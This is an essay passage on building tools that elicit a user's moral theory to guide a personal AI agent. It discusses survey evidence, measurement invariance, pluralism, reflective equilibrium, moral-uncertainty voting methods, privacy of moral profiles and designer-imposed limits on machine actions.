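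Four people changed their minds about whether a feature matters while explaining their view. One had said that a patient's future working hours should not count, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six people were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. A person who fills in missing information with different guesses on different days will give different answers even if their principles stay the same. Questions should therefore state every fact likely to affect the answer.

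Keswani and colleagues also asked participants which of five general strategies matched their own way of deciding. Many mixed up the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. The instructions may have encouraged this, because participants had to imagine sitting on a hospital committee, deciding cases and recommending rules for future ones. People's reasons for particular choices were more informative than their descriptions of their strategy, which supports asking about cases first.

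Attitudes to a machine's role varied even more. One participant worried that an AI system would not share their priorities. Three others hoped it would not, because they distrusted their own biases. They suspected, for example, that they favoured patients with dependents because they were parents. A tool that copied their judgements would reproduce the biases they hoped it would avoid. Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, and many wanted a human to make the final decision.

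Elicitation tools seldom offer the option of leaving the decision to a person. A machine may also fail to recognise when its user would hesitate. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models the same kidney choices that earlier researchers had given to people. People chose against the majority 17% of the time, while the models for which the paper reports this figure did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. This compares many different people with repeated runs of one model, so some difference was likely. But the models also rarely chose to toss a coin when they could, whereas people showed more indecision. Training on a small number of human decisions reduced the difference but did not remove it.

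For each kind of decision, a tool should therefore ask users what they think is right, what the machine should do, and whether the machine should decide at all. It should ask these questions at separate points in the session, since someone who has just answered the first may repeat that answer to seem consistent. If the answers differ, the user should decide which one the machine follows.

### Whether a question means the same everywhere

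All these comparisons assume that people understand the questions in the same way. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and usually test for it in three steps. First, the same items must group together in each population. Second, each item must be as strongly related to the underlying outlook in one population as in another. Third, people with the same outlook must give the same average answer to each item in every population. Researchers can apply one cut-off to everybody only if the scale passes the third test.

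A small difference in how people read a questionnaire's items can change how they are labelled. Suppose two people have the same outlook, and one averages 4.1 on the nine items of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. The other lives in a country where families expect to decide together about organ donation and the state has a recent history of political repression. This person reads the items on kidney donation and political oppression differently and answers each one point lower. Their average is 2/9 of a point lower, about 3.9, which is below the midpoint of 4, although they are no less utilitarian.

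Some patterns in moral judgment hold across many countries. *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (2020), by Awad and colleagues, found that people in every country studied accepted the sacrifice more readily in the switch case than in the footbridge case, though overall acceptance varied by country. Bago and colleagues (2022) tested related dilemmas in 45 countries and found that people in every cultural region objected more to a sacrifice that involved physical force. In Western countries, this effect depended on whether the harm was intended, but the evidence for other regions was inconclusive.

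The difference between a person's answers to the switch and footbridge cases is therefore safer to interpret across countries than either answer alone. Different levels of acceptance could come from different moral outlooks or from a general reluctance to intervene, like the one Gawronski and Ng describe among Japanese participants. A fixed cut-off for acceptance would count both as differences in moral theory.

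Before using a tool in a new country, a designer can ask local people to explain each question in their own words. Once enough people have answered, the designer can match respondents from two countries by total score and check whether they answer each item alike. Items that matched respondents answer differently need rewriting or removing. Setting a separate cut-off at each country's average would hide any real difference between the countries, though it would be easier. Even if most people in a country were utilitarians, the tool would label about half of them something else.

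## Whether people hold a single moral theory, and how an agent can use a mixed result

Even a well-tested tool may give utilitarianism and Kantianism almost the same score for one user. More questions might separate the two scores. But if the user doesn't judge by any one theory, more questions will only confirm the tie, and the designer has to decide how the machine should use that result.

### Tendencies that resemble theories

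Kahane and colleagues believe that ordinary people judge by tendencies rather than theories. A person with a utilitarian tendency pays attention to what matters in utilitarianism, such as how many people an act would help, but doesn't think that only those things matter. Tendencies come in degrees, and a person can be close to utilitarianism on one subject and far from it on another. Someone might risk their life for a drowning child but see no reason to give up an affluent lifestyle for distant strangers. Kahane and colleagues put the median British donation to charity at £168 a year. A tenth of the median salary, the share that many effective altruists pledge, would be about £2,700, and strict utilitarianism arguably requires far more.

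Their best evidence is that impartial beneficence and instrumental harm are almost unrelated in the general public but closely linked among moral philosophers. People who reasoned from the idea that only total well-being counts would tend to accept both or neither, so the result suggests that few people reason from it. It doesn't show that nobody does, or rule out that people hold some other theory. For example, a believer who settles every moral question by asking what God commands has a single theory, but the Oxford scale can't detect it.

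### Several concerns, or no principles

Utilitarians and Kantians are usually monists, who trace right and wrong to one basic value. Pluralism, as LibreTexts' *Ethical Pluralism* defines it, allows for several basic values that don't reduce to one another. Gill, in *Humean Moral Pluralism*, argues that a pluralism based on human sentiments describes our moral experience more accurately than Kantianism or consequentialism does. In a 2008 paper, he and Shaun Nichols also made the psychological claim that people typically judge by several moral rules, which arise from human emotions.

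A common argument for pluralism starts from regret. Suppose Zanele promises her dying neighbour a headstone, then spends his money on saving a child's life instead and regrets breaking her promise. Many people would say that she did right but still owes him something, perhaps a cheaper stone when she can afford it. If only well-being mattered, it would be hard to see what she could owe a dead man. A utilitarian can reply that such regret is useful because people who break promises without it tend to break too many. Both explanations fit Zanele's regret, so it doesn't prove that she is a pluralist.

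Pluralism is a bigger problem for labeling a person's moral theory than for predicting her decisions. If Zanele always weighs promises against lives in the same way, a program can learn the weights and predict her choices. She has a moral theory in the ordinary sense, but it isn't one of Genet's four.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, denies that moral judgement needs principles. He argues that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. In one of his examples, you have borrowed a book from someone, which is normally a reason to return it to them, but then you learn that they stole it from the library. Dancy thinks you now have no reason at all to return it to them.

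A defender of principles can answer that the real principle was always to return things to their rightful owner. Dancy's side can then look for a counterexample to the new version, and the exchange could go on for a long time. An elicitation tool doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a principle with a few clauses is good enough for the machine if it predicts a user's verdicts on new cases. A user would favour Dancy's view if they gave the same answers when cases were repeated but no principle predicted their answers to new ones. A machine could serve this user only by comparing each situation with cases they had already decided, and nobody could check its decisions against a stated theory.

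### Whether ordinary moral thought is coherent

Don Loeb raises a different doubt. According to *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry* (2014), a commentary on his work, Loeb claims that philosophers cannot settle what moral language means without studying what ordinary people think and say, and that such study may support "moral incoherentism", the view that moral language has no consistent meaning.

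*Meta-ethical variability, incoherence, and error* describes a dispute among philosophers over whether a sentence such as "stealing is wrong" makes a factual claim or does something else, such as expressing disapproval. Loeb suggests that ordinary moral thought may contain elements of both, with no good reason to treat either as the true meaning.

If Loeb is right, a user might call fraud wrong as a statement of fact and call eating off a corpse wrong to express disgust. Averaging the two ratings would then combine a factual claim with an expression of disgust. But confusion about the meaning of "wrong" does not make a user's verdicts inconsistent. Someone can condemn every lie without a view on whether wrongness is a fact. Loeb's thesis is therefore a smaller problem for elicitation than a user who accepts principles that recommend opposite acts.

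### Reaching a theory by revision

John Rawls described a method for dealing with such conflicts, which he called reflective equilibrium. You start with your considered judgements, the ones you make calmly and with confidence, and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever you are less sure of. You continue until your principles and judgements fit together.

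In this invented example, Themba tells a tool three things:

- Everyone's well-being counts equally.
- He would pay for his daughter's piano lessons before a stranger's malaria treatment.
- A hospital must never favour its doctors' relatives.

The tool flags a conflict between the first two. Themba could give up the piano lessons, but he decides that his principle was too broad and limits it to people in public roles. He tests the new version on a traffic officer who stops his own sister for speeding, and concludes that the officer should fine her. The principle now fits all his judgements, but he didn't hold it when he started.

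Reflective equilibrium therefore shows how a person can reach a theory, but not that they already had one. Any tool that asks people for reasons and points out contradictions takes them through part of the same process, so it partly creates the theory it reports.

Building a theory during the session is often acceptable. A principle that Themba has worked out is a better guide for his machine than three conflicting judgements. But he has to make the revisions himself. If the tool had asked only "So shouldn't the lessons wait?", it would have pushed him towards utilitarianism. It should show him both ways to resolve the conflict, and tell him afterwards that his view changed during the session. Building a theory is not acceptable in a study presented as measuring what people already believe, or when the company that runs the tool has a commercial interest in one of the answers.

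Researchers can estimate how much a tool creates the moral views it reports by randomly assigning users to see the conflicts in one of two orders. Suppose the tool labels 60% of users utilitarian after one order and 30% after the other. Apart from sampling error, at least 30% of users would have received a different label had they seen the other order. An automated agent should not use labels that depend so heavily on the order.

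Philosophers have spent far longer than Themba on this kind of reflection, and they still disagree. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, in which virtue ethics had 37% support, and consequentialism and deontology had just over 30% each. This disagreement doesn't matter much to a tool that serves one user. A bigger problem for Genet is that its format cannot properly store virtue ethics, the most popular of the three.

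Individual philosophers seem to have more unified views than members of the public, judging by the answers that Kahane and colleagues collected. Training may produce this difference, or philosophy may attract people who already prefer unified views.

### Whether a partial match is worth having

Seakgwa's argument that detecting even a leaning towards a theory could serve users better than one fixed theory works only if the tool usually detects the right leaning. Suppose the machine's decisions match the user's own verdicts at a rate *m* when the label is right, *w* when it is wrong, and *f* when every machine follows the same fixed design. Choosing a theory for each user improves the average match only if the share of correct labels is greater than

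$$\frac{f-w}{m-w}$$

If *m* is 75%, *w* is 55% and *f* is 65%, the tool has to be right more than half the time to beat the fixed design. If a fixed design based on common-sense morality matches users 73% of the time, the tool has to be right more than 90% of the time. A fair comparison therefore has to use the best fixed design available.

To test Seakgwa's argument, a researcher could have people use the tool and, some weeks later, judge 40 new household decisions without seeing the label it gave them. The researcher would compare their verdicts with the decisions of four machines: one that follows the person's own label, one that follows the most common label, one that follows a randomly chosen participant's label, and one that follows a set of common-sense rules. If people's own labels do no better than random ones, eliciting them has achieved nothing. If they beat the random labels but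 not the common-sense rules, the tool detects something real, but users would be better off without it. The researcher should also ask participants which machine they would keep, without telling them which is which, because a machine can match most of a person's verdicts and still get the important ones wrong.

### Labels, domains and questions for the user

A result of "60% utilitarian, 40% Kantian" may mean that there is too little evidence to identify which theory the user holds. It may also mean that the user isn't sure which theory is right, or is a pluralist who firmly believes that both well-being and rules matter. More questions will reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. The tool should therefore include a question about whether users feel torn between two views or think that both considerations count.

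The most cautious way to get a single label is to assign one only when the leading score is ahead by a set gap. The gap should depend on how precise the scores are. If all scores have the same standard deviation and reliability, and their errors are independent, a lead is larger than chance error would usually produce when it exceeds

$$1.96 \times \text{standard deviation} \times \sqrt{2(1-\text{reliability})}$$

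With a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of 0.84, the required gap is about 17 points. The five-point margin suggested earlier for user 17 would then be much too small. The leading theory must also fit the user's answers well. Someone who agrees with 40% of the utilitarian statements and almost none of the others has a clear leading theory but rejects most of it.

An agent could also use a different theory for each domain. Lungile (an invented user) may want a robot that puts her interests first when it plans her meals, follows her church's rules on Sundays, and applies Kantian standards when it deals with tradespeople. Genet has no attribute for a domain, but a designer could store three records and a rule for choosing between them. Rautenbach and Keet warn against "moral chameleonism", which means changing one's moral outlook to suit each situation. Fixed domains mostly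 avoid this, because Lungile cannot pick whichever theory is convenient on the day. Domains can overlap, though. If a plumber comes on a Sunday and forgets to charge for a part, both the church's rules and the Kantian standards apply. Each domain also needs its own questions, so a tool with 18 questions would need 54 to cover Lungile's three domains.

A machine can also leave the difficult cases to its user. It works out what each theory with substantial weight recommends, acts if the theories agree, and asks the user if they don't. If a robot makes 40 morally significant decisions a day and the theories agree on 95% of them, it will ask about two a day. Asking is probably the best option for a pluralist, who may not know how to weigh two concerns until a real case comes up. It works badly in an emergency or when the user is drunk, like Mia. The tool should therefore go through the most likely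 conflicts with the user during setup, and the machine should choose whatever is easiest to undo if it gets no reply.

Finally, the tool can show users the decisions their machine would probably make and let them correct any mistakes. Each correction is new evidence about the user's theory. Users should give their own verdict before they see the prediction, since people readily accept and defend answers they never gave.

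It is less clear whether the machine should store a correction as an exception to a principle. Rautenbach and Keet do not allow exceptions. They argue that if a principle against lying has an exception for saving a life, someone will ask for another to prevent great harm, then one to prevent public humiliation, until the principle is useless. This is a good reason not to let users add exceptions whenever they like. But Zanele can accept breaking a promise to save a child without having to accept breaking one to avoid embarrassment. The tool can find her limit by asking about cases in between, such as breaking a promise to prevent a broken leg or a lost job.

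### Weighting the theories

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed a way to act on several theories at once. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapted it for programs that learn by trial and error. Each theory *i* has a credence *C<sub>i</sub>*, the degree of belief in it, and the credences add up to 1. The choiceworthiness *W<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is a number that expresses how good act *a* is according to that theory. The machine chooses the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

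$$\sum_i C_i\,W_i(a)$$

In this invented example, Lerato's profile is 40% utilitarian, 30% Kantian and 30% egoist. She is watching a film when a neighbour comes to the door and asks her robot whether she could help him carry a sofa.

| The robot's reply | Utilitarianism (40%) | Kantianism (30%) | Egoism (30%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She's out" (a lie) | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3.6 |
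| "She's busy" | 2 | 8 | 7 | 5.3 |
| "I'll fetch her" | 8 | 8 | 1 | 5.9 |

Fetching Lerato has the highest sum, 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, so the agent fetches her. But if the designer had scored egoism from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the scores in its column would be 16, 14 and 2. "She's busy" would then have the highest sum, 7.4, against 6.2 for fetching her, although egoism itself hasn't changed.

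Ecoffet and Lehman describe the same problem with one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". The theory with the smaller unit gets larger numbers and dominates the sum. Kantianism has no rule for how many units of well-being a lie is worth, and Ecoffet and Lehman think some theories may have no common scale at all. They also mention that we might infer a scale from people's judgements. This makes most sense for a pluralist. Lerato could say how much the neighbour would have to suffer before the truth mattered less than his feelings, because such trade-offs are part of her own view. Someone torn between two complete theories may have no answer.

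Takeshita and colleagues built a system of this kind from three models trained on the ETHICS benchmark's questions about utilitarianism, deontology and virtue. They gave the theories equal weight, partly because philosophers are so evenly divided among them. On the benchmark's questions about common-sense morality, the combined system was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the single models. Part of this gain might come from combining any three models, since their errors partly cancel out. Three models trained on the same theory would have been a useful comparison. Three doctoral students in philosophy who assessed the system all said it would not help an expert, because it gave no reasons for its answers, and two said the same about non-experts.

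### Voting instead of a common scale

Ecoffet and Lehman instead propose "proportional say", the principle that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on its units. They tested two voting systems that apply it.

In Nash voting, a separate program represents each theory and receives the same number of votes to use over a series of decisions. The software multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory and carries out the act with the highest total. Each program learns to vote tactically, which makes compromise difficult. In one test, a trolley is heading for several people, say ten. The machine can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track with two people, or push a large man in front of the trolley.

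| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 |
| Push | −1 | −4 |

Switching is nearly the best option under both theories, but Nash voting almost never chose it. Each program cast all its votes for the option it ranked highest, so the machine pushed the man if utilitarianism had the higher credence and did nothing if deontology did. In a simpler test with a single decision, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track.

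Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating the votes directly from the scores. In its simplest form, for a single decision, an act's total is

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{W_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the average of theory *i*'s scores for the available acts and *σ<sub>i</sub>* is their standard deviation. In Lerato's case, the totals are −0.37 for the lie, 0.02 for "busy" and 0.35 for fetching her. Doubling the egoism scores also doubles their average and standard deviation, so the totals stay the same. In the trolley test, with 55% credence in utilitarianism, switching wins with 0.50.

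Some theories only rank acts. For these, Takeshita and colleagues score each act by counting the options that are worse and subtracting the number that are better. If, under Kantianism, the lie is wrong and the other two replies are equally acceptable, the lie scores −2 and the others score 1 each. Dividing these scores by their standard deviation gives the same Kantian votes as before.

If there are only two options and the software calculates the standard deviation separately for each decision, every theory that prefers one option gives it +1 and the other −1, no matter how important the decision is. Ecoffet and Lehman instead average the variance over the situations the machine is likely to face, so that a theory has more influence when more is at stake for it.

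Another weakness of variance voting is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose five people are on the main track and one is on the side track. If the software normalises within the decision, the machine diverts the trolley whenever credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" option, with a score of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The −300 increases the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that, after normalisation, the difference between one death and five almost disappears. The machine now diverts the trolley only if that credence is above 89%.

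This did not affect Nash voting in their test. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that, unless a single theory dictates every outcome, a voting rule without randomness will sometimes choose an act that every theory ranks below another, or let an irrelevant option change the result. For a household robot, variance voting seems the better choice because it can find compromises. But a robot in a kitchen with knives always has terrible options available, so the designer should remove those options before the software calculates votes.

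### The privacy of a stored moral profile

All these options require a record of what the user believes, and some require more detail than Genet's single label. Rautenbach and Keet recognise that storing a person's moral convictions securely raises ethical questions, but judge that the benefit outweighs the risk. Even their short record for Mia reveals a lot, because it also links to her Facebook page.

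The label "divine command theory" also reveals that someone is religious, and Genet's version identifies them as a Christian. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, with exceptions such as the person's explicit consent. South African law has a similar rule. A moral profile probably falls under both, even if the user never stated a belief and the tool inferred the profile from answers about gardens and sofas.

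An insurer might want to know whether a customer is an egoist, and the other side in a custody dispute might want to know the same about a parent. A company could use the profile to tailor its advertising, appealing to duty for one person and to self-interest for another. The safest design stores the profile on the robot, under a random identifier, and lets the user read and delete it. Visitors may still be able to guess the user's moral theory from what the robot does.

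Deleting the original answers after classification would protect users further, but it could hide scoring errors. User 17's label changed once the scoring errors in Seakgwa's questionnaire were corrected, and nobody could have discovered this without the original scores. A reasonable compromise is to keep the answers until a second session has confirmed the result, encrypted with a key that only the user holds.

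### Results that a designer may refuse to carry out

A tool may correctly find that a user is an egoist, like the abusive husband whose smart home might not call the police. Rautenbach and Keet mention the standard defence of egoism that a clear-sighted egoist won't harm others because society punishes people who do. The husband's case shows the weakness of this defence, since a house that doesn't report him makes punishment less likely.

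Excluding egoism from the list of theories would be both too strict and too lenient. It would be too strict because an egoist robot that bakes muffins for its owner does little harm to anyone else. It would be too lenient because the other theories can also lead to acts that most designers would refuse to allow. A utilitarian machine might harm one patient to help several, and a believer might add a command that permits cruelty to people outside the faith.

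It is better to limit what the machine does than what its user may believe. The designer lists acts that the machine will never carry out, and the machine uses the user's theory to choose among the remaining options. The list also has to include duties, because the smart home does its harm by staying silent. For example, it might require the machine to always call for help when someone in the house is being seriously hurt.

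Such a list works like a set of deontological rules that the designer has placed above every user's theory, so it is not morally neutral, and a convinced utilitarian will never get a fully utilitarian machine. Users should see the list before they answer any questions, so they can decide whether they still want the machine.
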